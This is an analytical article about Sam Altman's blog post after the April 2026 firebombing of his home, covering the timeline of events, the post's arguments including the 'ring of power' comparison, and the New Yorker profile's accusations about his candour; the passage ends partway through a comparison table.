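# Sam Altman's blog post after the April 2026 attack on his home

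## The attack, the magazine profile and the order of events

Before dawn on Friday 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. Later that day Altman published an untitled post on his personal blog. He opened with a photograph of his husband and their child, called a recent magazine article about him "incendiary", and admitted to mistakes in how he had run OpenAI. He compared the contest to control advanced AI to the "ring of power" in Tolkien's novels, and he asked everyone in the argument about AI to de-escalate.

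Readers soon disagreed about who was to blame for the danger and who should calm down. Some supporters of the industry, in the White House and in Silicon Valley, accused critics of AI of creating a climate of fear, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Others thought Altman was badly placed to ask for calm. He had spent a decade warning that AI might end humanity, as the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out in *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, and OpenAI had lobbied against laws meant to restrain companies like it. Three days before prosecutors publicly laid out a motive, Altman raised the possibility that the magazine article had put him in more danger. The order of events therefore matters, and news reports muddled parts of it.

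### Altman, OpenAI and AGI

Altman was 40 at the time of the attack and had run OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since 2019. According to Wikipedia's *Sam Altman*, he had dropped out of Stanford after two years and co-founded Loopt, a social network based on phone users' locations. In 2011 he joined Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches new technology companies.

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI has no agreed definition, but here it means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In his February 2025 blog post "Three Observations", Altman described the term as weakly defined and said that OpenAI generally uses it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. That is a somewhat lower bar, since "many fields" may not cover most intellectual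 work.

The idea that no single party should control such systems also appeared on Altman's blog in June 2025, ten months before the attack. He wrote that once researchers had solved the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people want, the next job was to make superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) cheap and widely available, and not too concentrated in any person, company or country.

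Doubts about Altman's fitness to hold power go back at least to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the company's staff threatened to leave, and within days he was chief executive again, with a largely new board. The magazine article revisited the dispute in 2026, and in his post Altman said he was not proud of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board", as quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*.

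### From 6 to 13 April

All times are San Francisco time.

- Monday 6 April: The New Yorker put online "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a long profile by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had interviewed more than 100 people and examined how Altman consolidated power at OpenAI. The print issue has the date 13 April, which can make the profile look later than it was.
- Friday 10 April, about 3:45 a.m.: Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and fled on foot. The time is Altman's; police put it at about 4 a.m. Altman wrote that the bottle bounced off the house. The authorities' account, as the Associated Press reported in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), is that it landed on an exterior gate and started a small fire. Nobody got hurt.
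- Friday 10 April, less than an hour later: A man turned up at OpenAI's headquarters, where surveillance video allegedly shows him hitting the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. OpenAI confirmed an arrest the same day and thanked the police, according to Dockery and Camino Gonzalez (2026), in *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*.
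- Friday 10 April, afternoon: Altman published the post.
- Sunday 12 April, shortly before 3 a.m.: Police responded to possible gunfire near the house. They arrested two people.
- Monday 13 April: State and federal prosecutors announced charges against Moreno-Gama. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house. He has pleaded not guilty, and in July a judge set his preliminary hearing for 19 August, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

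The profile had been public for four days before anything happened at the house. The Next Web (2026) gave a common but mistaken account of this order when it wrote that the attacks "bookended" the profile's publication, as though it had appeared between the Molotov cocktail and the gunfire. The actual order is compatible with Altman's suspicion that the profile raised the danger, but gives it very little support, because many other things happened in those four days.

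### The hour of the post

Reports differ on when Altman published the post. TheWrap and Platformer say Friday afternoon, while The Next Web says Friday evening. Fortune (2026) says Altman posted his plea on X "the next morning", and Information Age, an Australian publication, dates the blog post to the weekend. Some reports give the date as 11 April.

Altman most likely published the post on the afternoon of Friday 10 April. TheWrap refers specifically to the blog, while others refer loosely to a statement or to X. Platformer independently agrees with TheWrap, though it later calls the text a "weekend blog post". A snapshot on frontpage, a site that mirrors the technology forum Hacker News, shows the link to Altman's post more than an hour old, with 119 points and many comments. The same snapshot shows a 37-minute-old story about the splashdown of NASA's Artemis II moon mission, which was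 also on 10 April. So the post was public by then in San Francisco, and the date of 11 April is wrong there. Time zones probably explain most of the disagreement, since late afternoon in California is evening in New York and already Saturday in much of Europe and in Australia.

The morning version may come from the post itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Links Molotov Attack On Home* reports that Altman said he had written it early that morning and had not been sure he would publish it. He also described himself as "awake in the middle of the night and pissed". So he wrote the post within hours of the attack and published it at least eight hours after the attack.

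That gap affects how charitably to read the post. It is fair to make allowances for someone writing before sunrise, thinking of his family, after an attempt to burn his house, and the angrier lines read as if they were written in that state. But Altman also had most of a working day to reconsider what he had written, including the line about the article. How much he changed in that time, if anything, is unknown.

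Altman published the post about a day and a half before the gunfire, so he was responding only to the first attack when he appealed for calm. He also published it three days before federal prosecutors filed the complaint that describes a document found on the accused man, containing references to human extinction and threats against Altman. He may have heard something from the police by Friday afternoon, but the public had not, so anyone judging his remark about the article that weekend had very little to go on beyond the order of events.

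### Was the gunfire a second attack?

Many headlines said that Altman's home had been hit by gunfire or attacked a second time. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed its headline's claim to police. Information Age reported that the house had been attacked twice over the weekend, and TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend* called the gunfire a "second home attack". *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) opened with two attacks in three days, but said a few paragraphs later that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman.

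The police's written account is much less detailed. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), officers responded at about 2:56 a.m. to "possible shots fired". Investigators learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around that time, traced the car to its owner, and detained a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old. They seized three firearms in a search. The release, issued at 4:30 that afternoon, did not name Altman or identify the residence as his.

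Police booked the two for negligent discharge of a firearm, Fox News reported. California has a separate, more serious offence for shooting at an inhabited house, so the lesser charge suggests that officers did not think, at that stage, that they could show the pair had aimed at one. This is only modest evidence, because booking charges are provisional. OpenAI's statement is stronger evidence. A spokesperson told Fox News on Monday morning that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. OpenAI would have had every reason to take a second attempt seriously, since its chief executive had survived a firebombing two days earlier, and it presumably had its own security staff at the scene.

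Most likely, then, two people fired, or may have fired, a gun near Altman's house, and it was a coincidence that he was in the news at the time. It is unclear how their case ended, and a later finding that they meant to hit the house would change this conclusion. On the evidence from April, though, "attacked twice" was an overstatement, and the Quiroz-Gutierrez article still made it on 14 April, a day after OpenAI's denial.

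The error matters to the wider argument because two attacks by unconnected people within 48 hours would look like the start of a wave, and would make it much more plausible that something in the public conversation was provoking people to violence. A single attack, allegedly by one man acting alone, is weaker evidence for any claim about the effects of rhetoric.

### The public mood

Many people were already uneasy about AI before the violence. Stanford University's annual AI Index, published on 13 April, found that 52% of people worldwide felt nervous about AI products and services in 2025, up two percentage points from the previous year. In the United States the figure was 64%, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The index also found that most people still thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks, according to the Associated Press. The New Yorker profile cannot have influenced these answers,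 because they were given in 2025.

A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis who had backed a plan for a data centre in his district. Gibson said he found a note under the doormat reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by the following Monday the police had shared no details of a suspect or motive, and that the FBI was helping with the investigation. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases in the past year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

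Most opposition took ordinary forms. In the same week as the attack, a town of about 12,000 people near St Louis voted out all the incumbents on its council, which had approved a data centre.

Reporters tended to treat the attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco as signs of a single backlash. This is partly right, since both targets represented the expansion of AI in some way, but the complaints behind them are quite different. People who live near planned data centres mostly object to higher electricity bills, noise and the strain on local water and power. The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama was about AI killing everyone. Softer language about extinction might conceivably matter to someone with that fear, but it is hard to see what it would do for people who object to a data centre near their homes.

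## What Altman wrote, part by part

Altman's post begins with his family and the magazine article, moves on to what he believes about AI and what he regrets at OpenAI, and ends with the fights between AI companies. His remark about hesitating to publish comes from the message on X in which he linked to the post, not from the post itself. Torre News' *OpenAI CEO's home hit with Molotov cocktail* (2026) reproduces that message. Free Press Journal combined it with the post.

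The wording suggests that he did little editing, since it contains three slips that a press office would normally have caught. TheWrap quotes him putting the attack at "3:45 am in the morning" and wishing he had "learned more faster". The third is a missing "the" in "making sure democratic system stays in control". The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* and Free Press Journal's report both quote the phrase that way, so the slip is probably Altman's own.

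Altman also speaks for OpenAI in the post, though it is on his personal blog. He switches between "I" and "we", and "we" often means the company, as when he describes its intentions: "We want to be a voice and a stakeholder".

### The photograph and the article

The photograph shows Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, and their child. Altman wrote that he loved them "more than anything", according to Business Today. "Images have power, I hope," he added. The family normally tries to stay private, but he published the picture because he thought it "might dissuade the next person from throwing a Molotov cocktail at our house", whatever that person thought of him.

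Here Altman appeals to someone who already dislikes him. He asks that person only to notice that other people live in the house, not to think better of him or of AI. He also writes of "the first person" and "the next person", so he evidently feared another attack.

After discussing images, Altman wrote, "Words have power too," and mentioned "an incendiary article about me a few days ago". Someone had told him the day before that the article was coming out when people were already very anxious about AI, and that it made things "more dangerous" for him. He had brushed this aside, but now, awake and angry in the night, he thought he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives".

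Altman almost certainly meant the New Yorker profile, given the timing and the subject, though he did not name the article. At this point in the post, he complained about its effect but did not dispute anything in it.

Altman passed on another person's view that the profile had raised the danger to him, and implied that he now took this view more seriously. He did not write that the attacker had read the profile, or that it had caused the attack. The Decoder went further than the text when it reported that Altman believes the attack is tied to the profile. Its reading is understandable, because the passage comes directly after his account of the attack and "I brushed it aside" reads like an admission that he should have listened. But he could suspect that the profile made an attack more likely without believing that it caused this one. Altman later withdrew the word "incendiary".

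If Altman's account is accurate, the conversation took place on Thursday 9 April, before the attack, so the worry was not entirely hindsight. Nobody else has confirmed the conversation, and Altman did not say who the other person was.

### What he believes about AI

Altman wrote that it seemed as good a time as any "to address a few things", and he started with his beliefs. He wrote that working towards prosperity for everyone, empowering people and advancing science and technology "are moral obligations for me". He said AI would be "the most powerful tool for expanding human capability and potential" that anyone had seen, and that demand for it would have practically no limit. He believed the world "deserves huge amounts of AI" and that the task was to work out how to provide it.

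The word "obligations" matters to Altman's case because, if he is right about the benefits, slowing AI down would harm people who would otherwise have got better medicine or cheaper education sooner. Many people see slowing down as the cautious option, which does little harm if the fears turn out to be wrong. Altman had made his point more concretely in "Abundant Intelligence", a 2025 essay on building data centres, where he imagined that 10 gigawatts of computing power might be enough for AI to find a cure for cancer or to give every student on earth a personal tutor. With too little computing power, someone would have to choose between the two. The example is speculative, but it shows why he treats the quantity of AI as a moral matter.

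After the optimism, he conceded that "it will not all go well", a line that a reader pasted into the Hacker News discussion copied on frontpage. He called the fear and anxiety about AI "justified", because society is going through its largest change "in a long time, and perhaps ever". On Altman's own account, then, people have good reason to be afraid and have not simply misunderstood the technology.

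Altman's answer to the fear started with safety, which he wrote "we have to get right". He meant more than aligned models (AI systems that reliably do what people want). He called for an urgent "society-wide response" to make society resilient to new threats, including policies to help people through "a difficult economic transition". The distinction is sensible because a perfectly obedient model could still help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, or do a job that someone depends on for a living. AI companies therefore cannot deliver safety on their own, and governments have to do a large part of the work.

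Altman then states the belief that matters most for the rest of the post, that "AI has to be democratized; power cannot be too concentrated". The Decoder summarises him as saying that no small group of companies should control the technology.

"Democratized" can mean at least two things here: that many people get to use AI, or that the public decides how companies build and deploy it. A company could sell cheap access to billions of people and still make every important decision itself. *Our principles*, a corporate statement of much the same outlook that OpenAI published later that April, separates the two meanings more clearly. In it, OpenAI promises access for everyone and says that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by the labs alone. Altman seems to have meant both too, judging by what he wrote about democracy later in his post.

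The last belief he lists is that people will have to adapt quickly as they learn more about superintelligence. "No one understands the impacts of superintelligence yet," he wrote, though he was sure they would be immense. His earlier writing also usually treats society's ability to adjust as the main safeguard against mistakes. Somebody with severe fears about AI is least likely to accept this part of his case, because adapting only works if the early mistakes are survivable.

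### Pride, regret and the apology

The next part is about Altman himself. He wrote that he had been thinking about the coming trial with Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, and remembered how he had "held the line" against the "unilateral control" Musk wanted over OpenAI. He said he was proud of this, and of the narrow path that had kept OpenAI in existence afterwards.

Altman was proud of the company's record too. The Decoder summarises the passage as saying that OpenAI had, against the odds, built powerful AI, raised the money for the infrastructure behind it and delivered services on a large scale. Many companies claim they will change the world, and Altman thought OpenAI had actually done it.

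Altman then wrote that he was not proud of "being conflict-averse", which he said had caused "great pain for me and OpenAI". He also regretted handling himself badly in the conflict with the previous board, which led to "a huge mess for the company". In the passages TheWrap quotes, Musk appears in the part about pride, as the case in which Altman did stand firm, though TheWrap's summary links the Musk trial to his aversion to conflict.

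After these two regrets, in a line that many reports picked out, Altman wrote that he had made "many other mistakes" over the course of OpenAI's "insane trajectory". In the same sentence, he called himself "a flawed person in the center of an exceptionally complex situation" who was "trying to get a little better each year" and "always working for the mission".

TechRadar and PC Gamer both stopped quoting at "situation". In the shorter version, Altman admits a fault and mentions difficult circumstances. In the full version, he also claims that he is improving and that his motives were sound throughout. A reader who sees only the shorter version will think he conceded more than he did. The claim about his motives is the most contestable part, because his critics dispute that he always put OpenAI's mission first. Still, the sentence comes straight after two admissions and concedes further mistakes,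 so it would be unfair to call it an excuse.

He then wrote that everyone had known from the start how high the stakes were, and that this would amplify disagreements between "well-meaning people I cared about". He added that living through the conflicts, and often having "to arbitrate them", was different from expecting them, and that they had done serious harm. He apologised to "people I've hurt".

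Altman apologizes in general terms, without saying who the people are or what he did to them. The only mistakes he identifies are his aversion to conflict and his handling of the board. His remark about arbitrating is also a little generous to himself, since he was a party to the most damaging conflict, his 2023 removal, rather than an arbiter of it. He may well have had other conflicts in mind.

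Altman took more of the blame in the April 2026 post than he had in "Reflections", an essay from January 2025. In the essay he described his 2023 removal as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wished he had done things differently and hoped he had become a better leader. In the post he called his own behaviour bad and did not mention anyone else's share of the blame, though he still did not say what the behaviour was.

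Altman also wrote that OpenAI had become a major platform, was no longer a start-up, and now needed to "operate in a more predictable way". He seems to be conceding that a company so many people depend on shouldn't be run like a young one, where a founder improvises and settles disputes in person.

### The ring of power

Altman's thoughts about the industry start from a puzzle: why has there been so much "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies? His explanation is short, and a couple of its steps are only implied. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

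1. People who come to believe that AGI is possible cannot go back to seeing the world as they did before. In Altman's words, "Once you see AGI you can't unsee it."
2. Control over AGI would bring enormous power, so it starts to seem more important than anything else who has that control.
3. Some people conclude that it had better be them. Altman calls this a "totalizing philosophy", meaning roughly a belief that crowds out other considerations.
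4. This belief "makes people do crazy things", and the drama between the companies is the result.
5. Giving control to a more trustworthy person would not solve the problem, since the pursuit of sole control does damage whoever takes it up.
6. Nobody should therefore have sole control. The only solution Altman could come up with was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring".
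7. There are two obvious ways to bring this about, which are "individual empowerment" and keeping the democratic system in charge.

Altman did not spell out that controlling AGI would bring enormous power or that putting a better person in charge would not help, but his argument depends on both claims. Without the second, a reader could accept the rest and conclude that the world should simply choose carefully who controls AGI.

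"I don't mean that AGI is the ring itself," Altman wrote. He meant the philosophy of "being the one to control AGI". PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his disclaimer but then describes his solution as sharing the one ring. That is wrong, because Altman's solution is for people to share the technology and for nobody to have the ring.

In Tolkien's novels the ring corrupts most of those who touch it, including people who want to use it for good, and the only safe course is to destroy it. If AGI were the ring, the lesson would be that nobody should build it, which is close to what some safety advocates think. But in Altman's version the ring is the ambition to control AGI alone, so he can take the warning seriously and go on building.

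This argument is obviously convenient for the head of OpenAI, but it could still be right. It depends on AGI being like the many powerful technologies that have spread widely without any one person controlling them. If the first company to build AGI gained a permanent lead, building it would be the same as holding the ring, and public access would not change who was in control. Altman's comparison does not show which outcome is more likely.

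The argument's best feature is that it doesn't depend on anyone being a villain. It can explain why people who liked and respected each other ended up in bitter fights, which is how Altman describes OpenAI's history. It also gives anyone who accepts it a reason to deny Altman sole control, however good his character, so it answers doubts about his fitness for power better than a request for trust would have. His refusal to give Musk unilateral control is consistent with the argument too, at least as Altman tells the story.

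His two remedies may conflict. Giving individuals more power means letting them do more with AI, and a democratic majority may want to forbid some of it. Altman had acknowledged a similar conflict in "Three Observations", where he wrote that balancing safety and individual empowerment would require trade-offs. In that essay he leaned towards empowerment, because the other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI for mass surveillance. In the ring passage he names both remedies without saying which should take priority.

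Altman wrote that "it is important that the democratic process remains more powerful than companies", a line Platformer quotes with approval. He said that laws and norms were going to change, and that the industry had to work within the democratic process even when it was "messy and slower than we'd like".

Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted a voice, "but not to have all the power". PC Gamer asks why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder at all if the aim is to democratise the technology. This objection seems weak, since companies in a democracy routinely get a say on laws that affect them. The more serious problem is that Altman's wording would still allow a company to have most of the power.

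### The closing appeal

Near the end, Altman empathised with people who dislike technology and accepted that "technology isn't always good for everyone", as Inshorts' *I empathise with anti-tech sentiments* quotes him. But he believed that, overall, progress could make the future "unbelievably good for your family and mine". The mention of families recalls the photograph and suggests that his child and the reader's relatives have the same interests.

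He welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate" about AI. While that debate went on, he wanted people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", and in the same sentence he hoped for "fewer explosions in fewer homes", both literal and figurative.

### How it differs from his earlier essays

TechRadar thought the post a striking move for an executive who normally prefers "polished futurism to raw confession". "Polished futurism" is a fair description of most of what Altman had published on his blog over the previous year or so. In "The Gentle Singularity", from June 2025, he announced that "the takeoff has started" and predicted that living through it would feel "impressive but manageable". He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but went straight on to how much richer the world would be. He thought people had got used to AI after some initial shock and would keep adapting. In the April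 post, Altman expresses much the same hopes for the technology, but he no longer writes as if the public's alarm will wear off by itself.

"Three Observations" differs even more from the April post in style. Technology writer M.G. Siegler remarked in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that although it appeared on a personal blog, it read rather like an official OpenAI statement laying out talking points. Altman thanked three people for reviewing drafts and added a footnote explaining that his use of the term AGI was not meant to affect OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

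"Reflections" is the exception, and it makes TechRadar's contrast a little too neat, because Altman wrote personally there before anyone had attacked his home. He described losing his job on a video call in a Las Vegas hotel room, which felt "like a dream gone wrong", and called the preceding two years the most unpleasant of his life so far. His attitude to critics changed more. In "Reflections" he wrote that when a company leads an important industry, "lots of people attack it for all sorts of reasons", especially its competitors. In April 2026 he called the public's fear justified and invited criticism, though only after describing one substantial piece of it as incendiary.

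## What the New Yorker profile reported and how the post answered it

Altman called the profile "incendiary" but did not describe its contents. Farrow and Marantz devoted much of it to whether people can believe what Altman tells them and whether the head of a company like OpenAI should have to be more honest than other executives. The two faults he admitted in the post relate to these questions, but he did not address most of the specific accusations.

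### How Farrow and Marantz worked

The reporters spent 18 months interviewing Altman's current and former colleagues and also read private messages and documents, according to Il Post's *Di Sam Altman non si fida nemmeno chi ci lavora assieme* (2026). Katie Couric Media's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman and the Fight Over AI’s Future*, an account of an interview with Farrow, describes hundreds of pages of internal records. The profile was about 16,000 words long.

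Altman cooperated with the profile. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio conversation with the New Yorker's editor, David Remnick, Farrow said they had spoken to Altman more than a dozen times by the end of the fact-checking. The profile therefore includes Altman's replies to many of the accusations, and he must have had a fair idea of what it would say before it was published.

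Farrow and Marantz started with Altman's 2023 removal, which people at OpenAI call "the blip". The board gave almost no reasons at the time. Farrow told Couric that the directors kept quiet because of legal advice that some of them now accept was bad. For more than two years, people in Silicon Valley wondered whether the directors had known of a single, terrible act. Marantz told Remnick that he and Farrow found no such act, but did find many smaller episodes, most of which would look unimportant alone. For example, Altman had allegedly offered two people the same job and told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream.

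This makes the profile hard to refute or confirm. Altman could give an innocent explanation for any one episode without disproving the pattern. But to judge whether the pattern is real, readers have to trust the reporters' choice of episodes, because 18 months of asking about anyone's honesty would turn up some bad stories.

### What was already public

Much of the criticism was old. Fortune (2025) had already quoted Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, as saying he didn't think Altman should "have the finger on the button for AGI". The same report said that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had told staff in 2023 that she was not comfortable with Altman leading the company to AGI. It also said that Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and later founded its rival Anthropic, thought Altman's tactics amounted to "gaslighting" and "psychological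 abuse". Fortune took all this from the journalist Karen Hao's earlier work.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, had made more specific accusations in a 2024 podcast. According to Fortune (2024), she said that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without warning its board, that Altman did not tell the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". She also said that he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favorable to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that all four directors who voted to dismiss him had concluded they couldn't believe what he told them.

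Farrow and Marantz mainly added written evidence. Farrow said nobody had made Sutskever's memos public before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had followed the 2023 removal closely, wrote in *OpenAI #16* that the profile agreed with his own earlier reporting and contained a handful of meaningful new details or confirmations. That seems about right. The profile would not have changed the mind of someone who had read Hao and listened to Toner, but it would have given them better grounds for their view of Altman.

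### The memos and the notes

In autumn 2023 Sutskever compiled about 70 pages on Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, for the board. The pages consisted of Slack messages and personnel documents, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reported that one memo opens by accusing Altman of lying consistently. Sutskever concluded that such behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". According to Mowshowitz, Sutskever was afraid of Altman and sent the material as disappearing messages.

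Sutskever wrote the memos to persuade the other directors to act, so they are more a case against Altman than a neutral record. They are good evidence of what he believed at the time. The Slack messages could be stronger evidence than his commentary if they contain Altman's own words, but readers of the profile see only excerpts, which Mowshowitz regretted.

In a separate collection of notes, Dario Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Farrow and Marantz point out that he and Sutskever were never close friends and still reached similar conclusions, which makes it less likely that one persuaded the other. Commercial rivalry is at best a partial explanation for their views. Both men now run companies that compete with OpenAI, but Sutskever compiled his memos while he still worked there, and Amodei's disputes with Altman also date from his time there.

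Amodei's most checkable story is about OpenAI's investment deal with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter contains a "merge-and-assist" clause, which promises that if another safety-minded project comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with this clause at the top, and Altman agreed to protect it. As the deal was about to close, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any merger, which would have made the promise nearly worthless. Altman denied the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud to him and then got a colleague to confirm it. Altman told the magazine he doesn't remember this.

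If the conversation took place as Amodei describes, Altman was presumably wrong about whether the contract contained the provision. It is less clear that he was lying, since chief executives sometimes misremember long contracts. Only the people in the room could say whether he behaved like someone who had made a mistake.

Months later, according to the notes, Altman summoned both Amodeis and told them he had it on "good authority" from a senior executive that they were plotting a coup. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who denied saying anything. Altman then denied making the accusation, according to an unnamed person who had heard about the exchange. Altman says he accused the pair only of "political behavior". If the notes are accurate, he contradicted himself within minutes and in front of witnesses, which is harder to explain as faulty memory than the mistake about the contract.

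### What the directors said

Board members saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted with a role that "entrusted him with the future of humanity", according to the profile as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). An unnamed board member called him "unconstrained by truth" and said he combined two traits that seldom go together, a strong wish to please people and be liked in every interaction and an almost "sociopathic" lack of concern about the possible consequences of deceiving them. Mowshowitz disagreed that the combination is rare. He thought plenty of people try to create good feeling in every conversation and pay little attention to whether what they say is true, and that Altman takes this common habit to an extreme.

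The accusations about safety are better sourced. ForkLog reported that at the end of 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety committee had approved features of an upcoming model, and that Toner asked for the documentation. ForkLog presented this as an example of the alleged deception, and it is consistent with what Toner said under her own name in 2024.

The profile also reported that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. One director, Tasha McCauley, heard of "the breach" only when an employee took her aside after the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said on the record that the matter was "completely ignored". The directors were supposed to oversee safety, and they could not do that if Altman decided which lapses they heard about, even if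 he thought this one too minor to raise.

Unnamed people who were on a call with Altman after his dismissal said that the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Mowshowitz noted that Altman doesn't recall saying this but didn't deny it.

### The inquiry after his return

When Altman returned, two new directors, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, were to arrange an investigation of his earlier conduct. The result came in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigators had conducted dozens of interviews, but OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" without explaining what had caused that loss. Taylor announced that the board had unanimously found Altman and Brockman to be the right leaders. OpenAI named three more directors at the same time.

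Farrow and Marantz reported that the inquiry produced no written report, only oral briefings. Many current and former employees said the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members thought the doubts might require another investigation. Mowshowitz took the profile to mean that the investigators looked only for possible crimes, and he called the exercise "mostly fake".

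Mowshowitz's verdict goes further than the evidence, because outsiders don't know exactly what the investigators asked. The lack of a published report has probably hurt Altman too. If the investigators did examine the accusations of dishonesty and found little in them, a published account would help him far more now than anything he could write on his blog.

### The promise to the safety team

In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment team" to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four unnamed people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it got between 1% and 2%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, told them on the record that the project was "a pretty effective retention tool". He said that when he complained, Murati told him to stop pressing because the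 commitment had never been realistic. The researchers also believed that OpenAI reserved its better chips for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024.

The accusation is against OpenAI as much as against Altman, and it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of his character. OpenAI published a figure, so its own records would show whether the team received it. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as "roon" replied that alignment remains one of the company's largest and best-resourced research programmes. Mowshowitz accepted that the company does such work but doubted it would be enough for superintelligence. Their exchange is about OpenAI in 2026 and doesn't explain what happened to the 20%.

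### Was the profile fair?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, praised the profile as "meticulously researched and sourced" in *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). He read it as reaching no firm conclusion about whether Altman is generally honest, but came away certain that Altman is "not a man of great integrity". Mowshowitz found the profile mostly fair but thought that Farrow and Marantz wrote in a style that makes things look suspicious, and that they could have cut a number of items. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare, presents the profile as a cohesive account "with receipts", although Farrow and Marantz wrote it.

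Manton Reece, a software developer and blogger who had taken Altman's side in an essay the year before, was much less impressed by the profile. In *Sam Altman profile misses the mark*, he wrote that it essentially repeated the 2023 complaint about candour, and that two talented reporters had written about "personality quirks and office drama" when they could have investigated what AI is doing to the economy and society. He had drafted the piece before the attack and dropped it, but decided to publish it after reading Altman's post because he considers the language around AI too extreme.

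Reece is right that the central accusation was old. But the board made it in 2023 without showing any evidence, and many people reasonably concluded that there might not be any. Publishing parts of the file that the directors acted on is new reporting, even if it leads to the same conclusion.

His complaint about personality is harder to dismiss. Farrow told Remnick that Altman apparently once claimed to be a champion table tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. Farrow offered the story to show how trivial the alleged untruths could be, but someone who thinks AI companies should answer to strong outside rules might wonder why it matters. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, found the profile persuasive. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, he asks whether someone outside the company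 should review Altman's decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help to make a biological weapon. The case for such a review would be nearly as good if Altman were scrupulously honest.

Another weakness is the many anonymous sources. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter said the profile contained "tons of anonymous attestations" to Altman's duplicity. People who depend on OpenAI for money or work have good reasons to stay anonymous, but their anonymity prevents readers from judging their motives.

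Farrow and Marantz reported that Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator, had told colleagues that Altman, before leaving the firm, "had been lying to us all the time". Graham replied on X that he remembered a narrower remark. Altman had told him that the firm's partners were happy, a partner said they weren't, and Graham answered that Altman was "either out of touch or lying to us". He also denied removing Altman over mistrust. Gruber pointed out that Graham defended his own conduct at length without calling Altman honest, and Mowshowitz thought that Graham's denial misdescribed the profile's claim. Gruber and Mowshowitz may both be right, but over several years colleagues could easily have come to remember a guess about one subject as a general accusation. The same may have happened to other remarks that nobody could correct in public.

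The profile also reported some things in Altman's favour. Farrow and Marantz spent months looking into a persistent and very damaging rumour about his private life, which his rivals had been spreading, and reported that they found nothing to support it. Farrow told Remnick that he did not come to see Altman as a villain and that Altman often believes what he says when he says it. A former board member made the same point. If they are right, "liar" is not quite the correct word, since lying requires knowing that what you say is false. That distinction may not reassure people who have to rely on what he says.

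### The accusations beside the post

The table sets the main accusations that the post touches on, or might have been expected to, beside what Altman wrote.

| Accusation or finding in the profile | Evidence for it | What Altman wrote in the post |
|---|---|---|
| He repeatedly misled colleagues | Documents (Sutskever's memos, Amodei's notes) and many interviews, a large share of them anonymous | He is not proud of "being conflict-averse" |
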